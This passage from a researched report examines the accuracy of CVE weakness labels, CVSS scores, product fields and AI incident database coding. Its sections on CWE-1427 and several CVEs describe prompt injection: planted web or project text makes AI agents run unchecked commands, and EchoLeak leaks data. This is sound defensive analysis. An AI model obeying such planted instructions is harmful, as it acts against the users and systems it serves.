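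Enrichment can make a record more complete, but it can also make a record that already had the right label less accurate. CVE-2024-25618 concerns a product that let people log in through an outside service and then connected them to any existing account with the same email address. The CNA correctly labelled this as improper authentication. The NVD's analysts labelled it as missing authentication, although the outside service did check who the user was. CVE-2024-42477 had a correct label when it was published, but enrichment added an unsupported memory-leak label three days later.

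A database could not correct most of the errors automatically by fixing a few common mix-ups, because the 434 errors include 384 different pairs of wrong and right labels, and nearly all of the pairs occur once. The only swap that stands out is an out-of-bounds read labelled as a write. In 80.5% of the errors, the wrong and right labels belong to different families, so grouping labels into broad families would not remove most of the errors.

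### Why the CNA predicts label quality better than severity does

The audit found no sign that analysts label dangerous flaws more carefully. Labels matched exactly for 49% of critical flaws, 50% of medium ones and 54% of low ones. The evidence contradicted between 3.1% and 3.8% of labels at every level of severity, and 3.7% of labels among 241 CVEs with published attack code. A researcher therefore can't get cleaner labels by keeping only the severe flaws, and the severity scores themselves also contain errors.

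The CNA that assigned the CVE is a better guide than severity to whether the label matches. Labels matched exactly for 84% of CVEs from Wordfence, a WordPress security company, but for only 39% of those from Red Hat. GitHub and MITRE, which together account for over 70% of the CVEs in the audit, were in between at 46% and 49%. Labelling habits could explain these differences. A team that routinely picks a broad type will do so for both minor and critical flaws. A severity score depends on what an attacker could do, which has little to do with how the team chose the label.

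Some of the difference between CNAs, however, may come from the kinds of flaws they handle. Labels for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run a malicious script, matched 89% of the time, compared with 47% for missing authorisation. A CNA that handles mostly cross-site scripting will therefore look precise even if its staff are no more careful than others. Nong and colleagues use this argument to explain the differences between projects and between programming languages, but they don't adjust their CNA figures for it.

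The CNA also predicts how precise a label is better than it predicts whether the label is wrong. The evidence contradicted none of Wordfence's 79 labels, but only about three contradictions would be expected at the average rate. GitHub and MITRE had contradiction rates of 3.5% and 4.1%, close to the overall figure. Nong and colleagues report a gap of about 70 percentage points between the most and least precise CNAs. Among the 15 largest CNAs the gap is 44 points, so the extremes come from organisations with 20 records or fewer.

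### Why agreement is not accuracy

A larger comparison produced figures that look better. Mosievskiy (2026), in *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label 318,979 CVE descriptions, because training a small classifier required cleaner labels. For the 244,866 descriptions that already had an NVD label, the model chose exactly the same label in 73.1% of cases. Agreement rises to 84.5% if a broader parent type or a narrower child type also counts.

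These percentages do not show that the NVD's labels are more accurate than Nong and colleagues found. Mosievskiy's model read only the descriptions and chose from 205 types, while CWEAgent chose from 842. When a description gives the consequence but not the cause, an analyst and a model can easily make the same mistake. For the Vim flaw, a model that saw only "heap buffer overflow" could have wrongly picked the label for a write, as the NVD did. Mosievskiy's model may also have seen NVD labels during training, in which case its labels are not fully independent of the NVD's.

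Disagreement between the model's labels and the NVD's is an equally poor measure of error. Mosievskiy checked 100 disagreements by hand and preferred the model's label in 72, the NVD's in three, and neither in the other 25. Mosievskiy often preferred the model's label because it was more specific, so the 72 NVD labels were not necessarily false. The only reviewer was also not a specialist in the CWE catalogue and read the model's reasoning before deciding, which could have swayed the decision in some close cases.

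### CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection

AI products make it harder to identify the root cause, because an attack may pass through a model before reaching ordinary code. In November 2024, MITRE added CWE-1427, a label for prompt injection. The label concerns how an application constructs prompts, specifically when it uses outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions.

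MITRE's first example is an application that explains the difference between two CWE types. It takes two identifiers from the user and inserts them into a question for a chatbot. An attacker follows the second identifier with an instruction to write a pirate poem, and the chatbot writes one. The programmer can fix this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits, because valid identifiers always have that form. The same fix wouldn't work for an email assistant, which has to accept ordinary sentences.

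The label CWE-1427 does not cover everything that people call prompt injection. MITRE advises that another label may be needed for jailbreaks, or when the application should not have trusted the source of the text. The second case can happen in indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model later reads. MITRE also says the weakness can arise at several points, including design, implementation, training, configuration and integration, so a reader who sees CWE-1427 can't tell whether to change the application or retrain the model.

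CIRCL's *CWE-1427* lists CVE records that use the label, and some fit it better than others. CVE-2026-123498 fits well because the mistake is in how a tool built a prompt, as MITRE's definition requires. The tool copied project titles word for word into the part of the prompt reserved for a coding agent's most authoritative instructions, so anyone who could edit a title could give the agent orders.

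The label on CVE-2026-114107, a vulnerability in a trading agent called Vibe-Trading, is more doubtful. An attacker could plant instructions in a web page, and the agent would then run commands with full control of the machine. The application passed the model's commands to the operating system without checking them against a list of permitted commands or asking for approval. The record's only label, CWE-1427, describes how the attacker's instructions reached the model, but checking the commands would have limited the damage even if the model still followed those instructions. The catalogue has a separate type for unchecked model output, CWE-1426, and the online guide *Prompt Injection* lists it among six CWE types related to the attack. CWE-1427 is defensible, but a developer who followed it might work on the prompt and leave the more dangerous flaw, the unchecked commands, in place.

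The catalogue's structure can also make a label look less accurate than it is. The audit's example of an unsupported extra label is in the record for CVE-2024-25639, a flaw in a chat application for AI models. The application displayed the model's answers without removing scripts, so instructions hidden in an untrusted document could make a script run in the user's browser. The CNA correctly labelled this as cross-site scripting. The NVD added CWE-77, command injection, which Nong and colleagues counted as an error because the attack involves no operating system command. But MITRE classes CWE-1427, prompt injection, as a type of CWE-77, so the analyst may have meant the prompt injection mentioned in the description, which would make the label too broad but not plainly false.

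### Which labels flaws in AI software receive

Labels specific to AI seem uncommon. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) used keywords to find 295 GitHub advisories that mention language models or related software, published between January 2025 and January 2026. The most common label was code injection (24 uses), followed by command injection and the unsafe loading of untrusted data (22 each). Shifat and colleagues found no weakness in the code that was specific to language models.

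They then examined 100 of the advisories using a list of ten AI-related risks from the security foundation OWASP. An advisory could fall under several risks. Two annotators linked 44 advisories to the supply chain (outside components that an AI product depends on), 20 to models with too much freedom to act, and 18 to prompt injection. The CWE labels alone would not have shown these risks, because a command injection gets the same label whether the attacker types the command or tricks a model into writing it.

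Shifat and colleagues used the labels as assigned, so their count can't establish that AI software has no new types of weakness. If CNAs habitually choose familiar labels, a count of those labels will show familiar weaknesses. CWE-1427 was available throughout the period, but at most three of the 18 advisories that the annotators linked to prompt injection carried it. Five were labeled as command injection and four as cross-site scripting. Those labels may be correct, because each flaw may stem from an ordinary bug.

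In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) classified vulnerabilities by how the attack works instead of by their labels. They collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components, and five researchers determined whether an attacker would need the language model to do something. A malicious model file that runs code when loaded would not meet this criterion, because the attack succeeds before the model produces any output.

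Only 41 of the 2,888 vulnerabilities (1.4%) qualified. Ma and colleagues left out cases with too little evidence, so the real number may be higher. Of the 41, 65.9% had one of four injection labels: code injection, SQL injection, command injection or the broader "injection". The researchers also grouped the flaws by what the model contributed.

| What the model does | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Writes code or an expression that the application runs | 20 |
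| Writes a database query that the application runs | 7 |
| Chooses a tool or the inputs to it | 7 |
| Writes text that the application displays unsafely | 4 |
| Writes output that the application misinterprets or passes on unsafely | 3 |

### Whether ordinary labels leave out too much

The concentration in four labels could mean that the CWE field hides what is new about these flaws, or that little about them is new. CVE-2025-46725, in the agent framework Langroid, supports the second view. An attacker could get an agent to write a malicious expression, which the application then evaluated as code. A programmer who sees the label "code injection" knows to stop evaluating untrusted text, and would make the same repair if the text came from a web form. MITRE's catalogue partly reflects this view, as its groupings for AI products include one for "General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products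 that Use or Support AI/ML Technology".

The ordinary label still omits information a defender needs. Someone who reads "code injection" may look for places where users can enter code and overlook the web pages and emails that the model reads. The fix can also differ, because an agent that is supposed to run commands can't reject them all. Its developers have to decide which commands it may run and when a person must approve them. Standard advice on command injection is mostly about separating commands from data, which does not settle those decisions.

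Ma and colleagues offer some evidence that the model's role in a flaw affects repairs. They tested 20 combinations of AI coding agents and models on fixing the flaws in their collection. Success rates were on average 10.8% lower for model-dependent flaws than for conventional ones, and in 16 of the 20 combinations, the agent fixed nothing in at least one model-dependent category. Some of these categories contain only a few cases, so a score of zero is not very surprising. The model-dependent flaws may also have been harder to fix for reasons other than the model's role.

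On balance, an injection label is correct when the code would be unsafe whatever the source of the text, but it doesn't fully explain how the attack works. A second label can supply the missing part. Some of MITRE's examples for CWE-1427 describe prompt injection leading to a second weakness, such as code injection. But a record can list several labels without explaining how they are related. The record for CVE-2026-123653, a vulnerability in a coding tool, lists both CWE-1427 and a label for mixing untrusted data with trusted data, without indicating which is the cause. A reader can't easily distinguish a useful second label from the unsupported extra labels that the audit found.

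### No audit of AI records alone

Nobody appears to have audited the weakness labels on AI records as a separate group. The closest data are a few rows in the results of Nong and colleagues. The evidence contradicted 1.5% of labels for Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, 1.0% for the AI agent OpenClaw, and 2.2% for CVEs from huntr, which specialises in AI. All three rates are below the overall rate of 3.6%, but they represent only six, one and nine flagged labels. CWEAgent also made more mistakes on these records than on the rest, so the low rates are not good evidence that AI records have better labels.

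The general figures are therefore only a guide, and probably a better one for open-source AI libraries than for hosted products. The audit covered only flaws with public patches, which excludes services such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copies of the record for EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw, have different weakness labels, and outsiders can't tell which label describes the root cause without knowing what Microsoft changed.

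## Severity scores and affected products

Security teams often check which of the vulnerable products they use, then decide what to repair first by severity score. A wrong score can delay an urgent repair, and a wrong product name can keep a team from noticing the flaw.

### The eight questions behind a score

A CVSS base score is calculated from the answers to eight questions, called metrics. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, defines the metrics in its version 3.1 specification.

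| Metric | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close must the attacker get? | Any network, a neighbouring network, the machine itself, physical contact |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low (no), high (yes) |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None, low (an ordinary user's), high (such as an administrator's) |
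| User interaction | Must somebody else do something first? | None, required |
| Scope | Can the damage spread to something that a different set of access controls protects? | Unchanged (no), changed (yes) |
| Confidentiality | How much protected information leaks? | None, low, high |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | None, low, high |
| Availability | How badly can the attacker disrupt the service? | None, low, high |

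Each answer has a fixed number. The exploitability part of the score is the product of the numbers for the first four metrics and 8.22. For confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), "none" counts as 0, "low" as 0.22 and "high" as 0.56, and they combine as 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A). If the scope is unchanged, the formula multiplies this result by 6.42 to get the impact part, adds the exploitability part and rounds up to one decimal place. If the scope changes, a different formula gives a larger impact part, and the total increases by 8%. Scores from 9.0 to 10 are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, and anything below 4.0 is low.

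CVSS scores are given to one decimal place, but the method is less precise than that. FIRST's experts sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups, then worked with the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced their ratings. They accepted deviations of up to 0.5, so a set of answers they meant to rate as high can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. The base score also doesn't account for how many customers a product has or whether lives or money are at stake. FIRST expects each organisation to consider these factors separately.

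### Scoring EchoLeak twice

Microsoft scored EchoLeak, the prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 9.3 (critical), while the NVD scored it 7.5 (high), according to GCVE's copy of the record. They agreed on six of the eight questions that determine the score. Both considered the attack easy and possible over a network, without an account or any action by a user. Both also rated the loss of confidentiality as high and saw no effect on availability. They disagreed about scope and integrity.

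| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Exploitability part | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Impact part | 4.72 | 3.60 |
| Total | 8.60 × 1.08 = 9.29 | 7.48 |
| Score after rounding up | 9.3 | 7.5 |

The record contains no reasons for either set of answers, but both are defensible. FIRST treats a database that serves only one application as part of that application. Copilot reads emails and files that employees also open in other programs, so one can argue that the leak spread beyond Copilot and changed the scope. One can also argue that the scope stayed the same, because Microsoft 365 controls access to all of this data and Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to see. On integrity, the attacker influenced Copilot's answer but didn't need to alter any stored file.

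Microsoft and the NVD's shared judgment that the attack needed no user interaction is also open to question, because the attack worked only after the employee asked Copilot a related question. In stored cross-site scripting, malicious code similarly sits on a web page until somebody visits it, and CVSS's official examples count that visit as user interaction. If an analyst treats the employee's question the same way, Microsoft's score falls to 8.2 and the NVD's to 6.5. Depending on these scoring choices, the same attack can be rated medium, high or critical.

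Attack complexity is especially hard to rate for AI products. FIRST reserves "low" for attacks that an attacker can expect to repeat successfully, but a model may follow hidden instructions in one conversation and not in the next. CVSS doesn't specify how to rate an attack that works half the time. Rating the complexity as high would lower the 6.5 score to 5.3.

### How often human scorers disagree

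The disagreement over EchoLeak is not unusual. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each from written descriptions. All the flaws were in ordinary software. They focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope because experienced scorers had told them these metrics cause arguments.

About 60% of participants answered "unchanged" and 40% "changed" for each of the five flaws used to test scope, even though the official answer is "changed" for two of them and "unchanged" for the other three. This suggests that many people were guessing or answering from habit. One participant compared asking ten people about scope to "10 coin tosses". For stored cross-site scripting, only 58% gave the official answer that user interaction is required.

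Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original flaws, and 68% of them changed a severity rating, which appears to mean at least one of the two. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Some ratings were for missing precautions, which several participants did not consider vulnerabilities, but the share that changed is almost the same without them.

Participants with more years of CVSS experience scored vulnerabilities no better than those with fewer. Consulting the official documents while scoring helped, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so disagreement across all eight metrics may be lower. More than half the participants said that colleagues always or often review their scores at work, which could catch some mistakes. Still, the study tested scope and user interaction, the two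 questions that make EchoLeak hard to score, and there is little reason to expect people to answer them more consistently for a chatbot.

### What a finder's report does to the score

Scorers usually depend on the finder's account of a flaw, and finders have a reason to stress the danger because bug bounty rewards typically rise with severity. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested how language models handle such accounts. The researchers collected 4,281 public reports from the bug bounty platforms HackerOne and huntr. They tested eight models on 240 huntr reports for which the vendor and the finder had agreed on an answer to every CVSS question. Each model was given up to four styles of prompt, for a total of 30 combinations of model and prompt.

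The best combinations chose the right severity level for 49.6% of the reports. Answering "medium" every time would have been right for 39.2%. Further training on other reports raised one small model to 56.3%, but the researchers had picked its training settings using the same 240 reports, so this figure is probably too high. Even the most accurate combination was off by 1.58 points on average.

Most of the errors were overestimates. Each combination scored at least 45% of the reports too high, and one scored 91% too high. Depending on the combination, 5% to 42% of the answers were off by two or more levels, such as rating a low-severity flaw as high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports as low.

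Feng and colleagues trace the overestimates to three distinctions that CVSS makes and that finders' reports tend to blur:

- **What could happen and what the report establishes.** One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and mentioned that the attacker could use this to plant login keys. The agreed score included no loss of confidentiality, because the flaw itself disclosed nothing. Every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss as high.
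- **How bad the damage is and whether it crosses a security boundary.** CVSS's own documentation includes a flaw in Microsoft Word that exposes all of a computer's system files. The scope is unchanged, because the same access controls cover Word and those files. All eight models answered "changed".
- **What is unknown and what is the worst case.** A report on a software library may not explain whether an attacker can reach the faulty function over a network. The models tended to fill such gaps with the most serious possibility.

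The explanation rests on a close reading of only four reports, and the last distinction is less clear than the researchers suggest. FIRST tells analysts to include only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve, but it also defines the base score as assuming "the reasonable worst case impact" across the places where people use the product. An analyst who assumes that some application exposes the library to the internet may be following the rules, so some of the models' overestimates could be defensible.

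These percentages measure how well models read reports, not how often published scores are wrong. Feng and colleagues treated the agreed scores as correct and counted every departure from them as the model's mistake. They also give no separate figures for AI software, although huntr specialises in it. The eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were well behind the best available by October 2026.

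Newer models may avoid only some of these mistakes. In a small trial on four reports, Claude Opus 5.5, which could run code and consult the specification, made no arithmetic errors. But one report described a website that let people change an account's email address without a password, and the model reasoned that an attacker could reset the password and take over the account. The finder had not claimed this. The model gave a score of 6.1, which fell to 4.2 when the researchers supplied a version of the report that separated the finder's claims from the demonstrated effect.

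For three of the four reports in the same trial, huntr and the NVD had published different severity scores. Two of the pairs differed by only 0.4 and 0.5 points, but huntr gave the email flaw an 8.1 and the NVD gave it a 3.5. Huntr assumed the account takeover when scoring it, so people can read more into a report than it claims, just as the models did. Four reports are far too few to show how often this happens.

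### Whether CVE descriptions leave out too much

Most people who look up a CVE record see only a short description, not the finder's full report. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave six models more than 31,000 of these descriptions and asked for a value for each of the eight CVSS metrics. The records covered software in general. GPT-5 did best, matching the published values 79% of the time on average. It was least accurate on availability, at 68%, and for 28.7% of the records all six models' availability values differed from the published one.

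If the models had made their mistakes independently, all six would have been wrong together on only about 0.4% of records. Something about the records or shared by the models must explain the overlap. The exact size of the overlap is uncertain because the paper also reports that all six models were wrong about attack complexity in 17.9% of cases, which is impossible if GPT-5 was wrong in only 15.3% of the same cases.

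Jafarikhah and colleagues conclude that many descriptions lack essential context. This is plausible, since a sentence such as "allows attackers to send crafted requests" does not show whether the service will crash. Combining the six models' answers raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point, as one would expect if the necessary facts were missing.

The direct evidence that missing information caused the errors is weak. Answers were no better for descriptions that were longer, named more products and organisations, or scored higher on a measure of information content. These measures are crude, because a long description can still omit the fact needed for a correct answer. The researchers also asked GPT-4o why it had misclassified a small sample of records. Its replies cited missing details and ambiguous wording, but the question encouraged criticism of the text.

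The published answers, which Jafarikhah and colleagues treated as correct, could also be wrong. People disagree about CVSS and often misunderstand its availability metric. FIRST defines availability as access to the affected component, such as a web service, and not to its data. When Wunder and colleagues tested this, 112 of 196 participants included data and 74 gave the official answer. If CNAs make the same mistake, six models that apply the definition properly will all be marked wrong on the same records. Models trained on similar texts may also make the same mistakes.

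The overlap therefore shows that the descriptions and the published scores often don't match, but not which of them is wrong. A better test would have several analysts score the same flaws twice, first from the description and then with the patch and the full report. If their scores were closer the second time, the descriptions probably lacked detail. If they still disagreed, the problem would lie more with CVSS or how people apply it.

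### Why the product field fits AI badly

The affected-product field was designed for software that people install, where a version number identifies the same code everywhere. A computer's owner can compare that number with the record to see whether the flaw is present.

A hosted AI service has no version number that a customer can check. The EchoLeak record has a dash for the version and lists no fixed version. Its machine-readable product name has an asterisk, which stands for any version, so a tool that matches only product names could keep reporting the repaired Copilot as vulnerable for years. The record also has an "exclusively hosted service" tag, which is a useful warning only for tools that read it.

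Model names are not much better at identifying the affected version. GPT-4o kept its name throughout the sycophancy episode of April 2025, so a record listing "GPT-4o" would cover the model's behaviour before, during and after the update. Dates would be more informative, but while OpenAI was restoring the old model, two users could have had different versions at the same time.

One model can also be part of many products. If a record lists only the model, a company that bought a chatbot can't tell whether the record applies unless the vendor discloses which model and version the chatbot uses. The CNA could list the products instead, but it is unlikely to know them all. Some products may not be exploitable, because their filters or permissions block the attack. Software libraries such as redis-py cause a similar problem, but a developer can usually find them in a project's list of packages.

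### The wrong ChatGPT

Product names can be ambiguous even when the vulnerable code is easy to identify. A developer known as dirk1983 published a PHP web interface called "chatgpt" that passes users' questions to OpenAI's models. Its file pictureproxy.php contained a server-side request forgery flaw, the same type that huntr had recorded for Open WebUI. MITRE published the flaw as CVE-2024-27564 in March 2024. Brine (2024), in *CVE-2024-27564 Information*, preserves the original description, which placed the flaw in "pictureproxy.php of ChatGPT" and mentioned neither dirk1983 nor OpenAI. Only the link to the project's GitHub page showed whose software it was.

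A year later, the security company Veriti noticed attackers trying to use the flaw. Its report *OpenAI Under Attack* (2025) placed the flaw in "OpenAI's ChatGPT infrastructure" and counted 10,479 attack attempts from a single internet address. The news site Dark Reading repeated the claim, and the law firm Quarles & Brady warned readers about a ChatGPT exploit without saying that another party made the software. Jericho (2025), in *ChatGPT Exploited by Threat Actors, Doom and Gloom! Or not*, criticised both and pointed out that the NVD had clearly identified the vendor by 21 January, about two months earlier.

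OpenAI denied that the flaw affected its service and, according to Hackread's *Hackers Exploit ChatGPT with CVE-2024-27564, 10,000+ Attacks in a Week*, said it had worked with the NVD on a correction. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this denial, but the record's link to dirk1983's code supports it. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Tool Vulnerability Exploited Against US Government Organizations* reported the same attacks and identified the right product, so a careful reader could have avoided the mistake.

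The attacks may well have been real. SecurityWeek describes an attacker probing the internet for vulnerable applications, which would include copies of dirk1983's project. Neither article identifies a successful break-in among the 10,479 attempts. Companies that used OpenAI's own service had no reason for alarm, but anyone running dirk1983's code could have read the headlines and assumed that OpenAI would fix the problem.

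MITRE's *CVE-2024-27564* (2024), revised on 20 March 2025, now lists the vendor as dirk1983 and the product as "mm1.ltd source code", with a warning that the project's name on GitHub is misleading. This should prevent further confusion with OpenAI, but someone who installed a project called "chatgpt" may not recognise the new name. CISA's addition to the same record still lists the product as "chatgpt", with dirk1983 as the vendor. That name is closer to what a user would search for, but readers could still confuse the product with OpenAI's if the vendor's name is left out.

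The severity score also varies between copies. The CVE record gives 5.8, with a changed scope and no effect on integrity, while Intruder's *CVE-2024-27564* (2024) gives 6.5, with an unchanged scope and a low effect on integrity. Both scores are medium, so this disagreement matters much less than the wrong product name.

### What NIST no longer fills in

The NVD previously aimed to add its own assessment of severity and affected products to every CVE record. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would do this routinely only for priority records. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but was still falling behind.

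NIST now gives priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and to flaws in software that federal agencies use or that a presidential order defines as critical, according to SecurityWeek. Other records still appear in the NVD, but NIST does not enrich them immediately. It also moved its backlog of records published before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and it will do so as resources allow.

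The effect depends on how much the CNA supplied. If it provided no severity score or usable product name, those fields may stay blank in the NVD, although CISA or a commercial database may fill them. The NVD would now fill in a record as empty as MITRE's original one for the redis-py bug only if the record met one of the priority criteria or someone requested it.

If the CNA did provide a score, NIST no longer routinely adds its own, even to priority records. This saves duplicate work but removes a check on vendors that score their own products. Under the new policy, the EchoLeak record might contain only Microsoft's 9.3, and readers would not see that another analyst could reasonably score it 7.5. A drop in visible disagreements would therefore not show that scores had become more accurate.

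Corrections will also reach the NVD's data less reliably. NIST used to re-analyse every enriched record that later changed. It now does so only when it knows that the change materially affects the data it added. A corrected product name should qualify, but NIST has to notice the correction first.

NIST gives no figures for AI products. A widely used assistant could qualify for priority because federal agencies use it, but a small open-source tool for running models probably would not unless attackers were already exploiting a flaw in it. NIST labels the records it sets aside "Lowest Priority", which refers to their place in its queue, and it acknowledges that some of them may have a high impact. A security team could overlook an unscored critical flaw if it mistook the label for a severity rating, or if it sorted records by score and left the blanks at the bottom.

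## How incident databases code harm and cause

Incident databases are meant to record what happened to people and why, whereas a vulnerability's severity score estimates what an attacker could do with a flaw. In the AI Incident Database (AIID), the editor's summary gives part of this information, and labels from human annotators or a language model may supply the rest.

### What the editor writes

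The AIID's current rules date from 1 October 2026. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to write a cautious title and a neutral one-paragraph description of about 500 characters that explains what happened, how AI was involved and who was harmed. Editors have no field for the cause, so they can explain why the system failed only in the title, the description or an optional note.

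Editors have to decide whether AI contributed to the harm, so they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If not, they classify the system as "implicated", which does not mean that it was solely responsible or that anyone has proved a defect. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, an event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. The database will therefore contain few examples of built-in safeguards that worked.

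Incident 516, the ChatGPT data leak, is a doubtful case under these rules because the redis-py bug could have mixed up users' data in any busy service built the same way, with or without a language model. Atherton and McGregor exclude a similar example, in which ordinary access controls expose data collected for a company's AI programme. But they define an AI system broadly enough to include its interfaces and databases, so an editor could justify the entry. A researcher studying only model failures would have to remove such cases by hand.

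An entry's wording should match the evidence. Editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for accusations and pending lawsuits, and state something as fact if the company admits it or a court finds it. If a company settles without admitting anything, the wrongdoing remains "alleged". Editors may not guess a system's developer from its style or popularity, and they should leave out technical claims that the sources don't establish. The title of Incident 645, which attributed Gemini's pictures to "training failures", would probably break the rule on technical claims.

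The summary also affects how much harm later readers see. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an entry about an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. The AIID's description mentions the 24 workers who went to hospital. According to one of the attached news reports, one worker was in critical condition and another 54 needed treatment. Both figures can be right, but someone who rates the harm from the description alone will miss more than half of the people affected.

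### Events that do not fit the form

The date field treats each incident as if it happened at a particular time. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues explain that it is unclear when the faulty components came into use, and also unclear when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. Editors now use the date of the event if they can find it, otherwise the date of the first harm, and the date of a lawsuit or news report only if they have neither. This makes dates more consistent, but a chart of incidents by year would still show the Dutch scandal as a single point.

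Repeated failures are hard to separate. One AIID entry covers a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, because public reports often lack the technical details needed to tell such crashes apart. The AIID has a category for "variants", which are separate events involving the same system, similar causes and similar harms. An editor can use it only if they know the system and have some idea of the cause. When the system is unknown, Atherton and McGregor recommend linking incidents more loosely, as "related".

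Some harms are spread across so many people that no individual victim can be identified. Incident 348 records a finding that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, but Paeth and colleagues argue that the system may have harmed society by polarising debate. The AIID's policy in 2024 was to include such cases. Under its 2026 rules, editors should file a statistical disparity as an "issue" if the source identifies no particular events, so a similar study might not be recorded as an incident today.

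Finally, the technical facts may be unavailable. Editors rarely know a model's weights or how a company configured the system around it, which is why nobody outside Google could establish which layer produced Gemini's pictures. Companies don't always know these facts either, because a customer may have connected the developer's model to other software, or the logs may be incomplete or destroyed. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps.

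### Labels for harm and labels for cause

The AIID hosts several sets of labels that other people have applied to its incidents. They differ most in how they handle doubt.

| Labels | Who assigns them | What they describe | How they express doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET harm taxonomy | Human annotators | Type of harm, and whether it occurred | "Maybe" if the link to the AI system is unclear |
| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | Annotators with technical knowledge | The system's purpose, its technique and the technical cause | "Known" or "potential" |
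| MIT taxonomies | A language model | Type of risk, and who or what caused it, when, and whether on purpose | "Other" |

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, developed the harm taxonomy and requires a direct link between the harm and the behaviour of an AI system. Annotators distinguish tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed and depends on social norms. They often can't tell whether an intangible harm happened or only could have happened. CSET repeatedly revised its definitions and examples to make annotators more consistent. Paeth and colleagues report, without giving a figure, that this reduced the differences between annotators but didn't eliminate them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experience.

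The GMF taxonomy, which Pittaras and McGregor present in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, records the causes of failures. Outsiders seldom know the exact cause, so experts infer likely ones. An annotator labels each cause "known" or "potential", copies the supporting passage from the news report, and explains the choice. For Gemini, an annotator could list both biased training data and hidden additions to prompts as potential causes, then change one to "known" if Google published more detail. This records the layer much better than a guess in the incident's title does. It works only if users keep these labels, because a chart that combines potential and known causes presents expert guesses as findings.

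GMF labels also leave out some incidents by design, because they cover only technical failures. A deepfake generator used for fraud, for example, may have worked as its developer intended. A missing cause label can therefore mean either that the taxonomy doesn't apply or that nobody has labeled the incident yet.

In 2024, 214 incidents had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels, which were at most 29% and 25% of the database. Coverage has probably fallen since. CSET stopped annotating in June 2024, after labelling nearly 300 incidents by its own count. That is less than a fifth of the 1,600 incidents that MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* now reports for the AIID. Incidents that happened after June 2024, including Grok's remarks about South Africa, cannot have labels from CSET's own annotators. If annotators have added no GMF labels since 2024, those labels cover about 12% of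 the current database.

### Machine labels under the MIT taxonomies

Simon Mylius built the tool that produces the machine labels, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker also uses it. As the AI Incident Database described it in April 2025, a language model reads all the reports on an incident, summarises them, lists the harms and assigns the type of risk and its cause. In a second step, the model rates the severity of each harm in ten categories, such as physical injury, financial loss and loss of privacy. It sees only the structured list of harms in this step, because commentary in the news reports had led to wrong ratings. The drawback is that the second step can't catch harms missed in the first.

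The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows labels for 988 incidents. The main cause is labeled "AI" for 699 of them, "Human" for 281 and "Other" for eight. "AI" applies when the harm arises from the system's own decisions or actions, and "Human" when people chose poor training data or used the system improperly. If a hiring program rejects women because its developers trained it on unbalanced data, both labels fit, but the field allows only one.

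"Other" is meant to include ambiguous cases, but the model used it for fewer than 1% of incidents. Outsiders seldom know the cause of a failure, so that share is implausibly low unless the field only reflects how the press described the incident, as it did for Incident 516.

The timing field is even less informative, because its value is "post-deployment" for 958 of the 988 incidents (97%). Harm to the public nearly always happens after release, but the mistake behind it may have been made much earlier. An incident caused by a bias that a model learned in training and showed two years later could easily be labelled "post-deployment". None of the MIT fields distinguishes training from a system prompt, a filter or application code, so they don't show which layer failed.

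Spot-checks suggested that the severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents, and by more for some. The AIID advises readers to treat trends in these labels as "illustrative". It also stores a short justification for each label, which makes individual mistakes easier to trace.

### How far raters agree

Mengesha and colleagues tested whether people reading AIID entries reach the same conclusions. Three people rated entries on injuries involving automated vehicles, and four rated entries on harm involving chatbots. For each entry, they judged whether it concerned the right subject and whether it described the harm in question, answering true, false or indeterminate. An entry was a full match if both answers were true. A small language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated the same entries.

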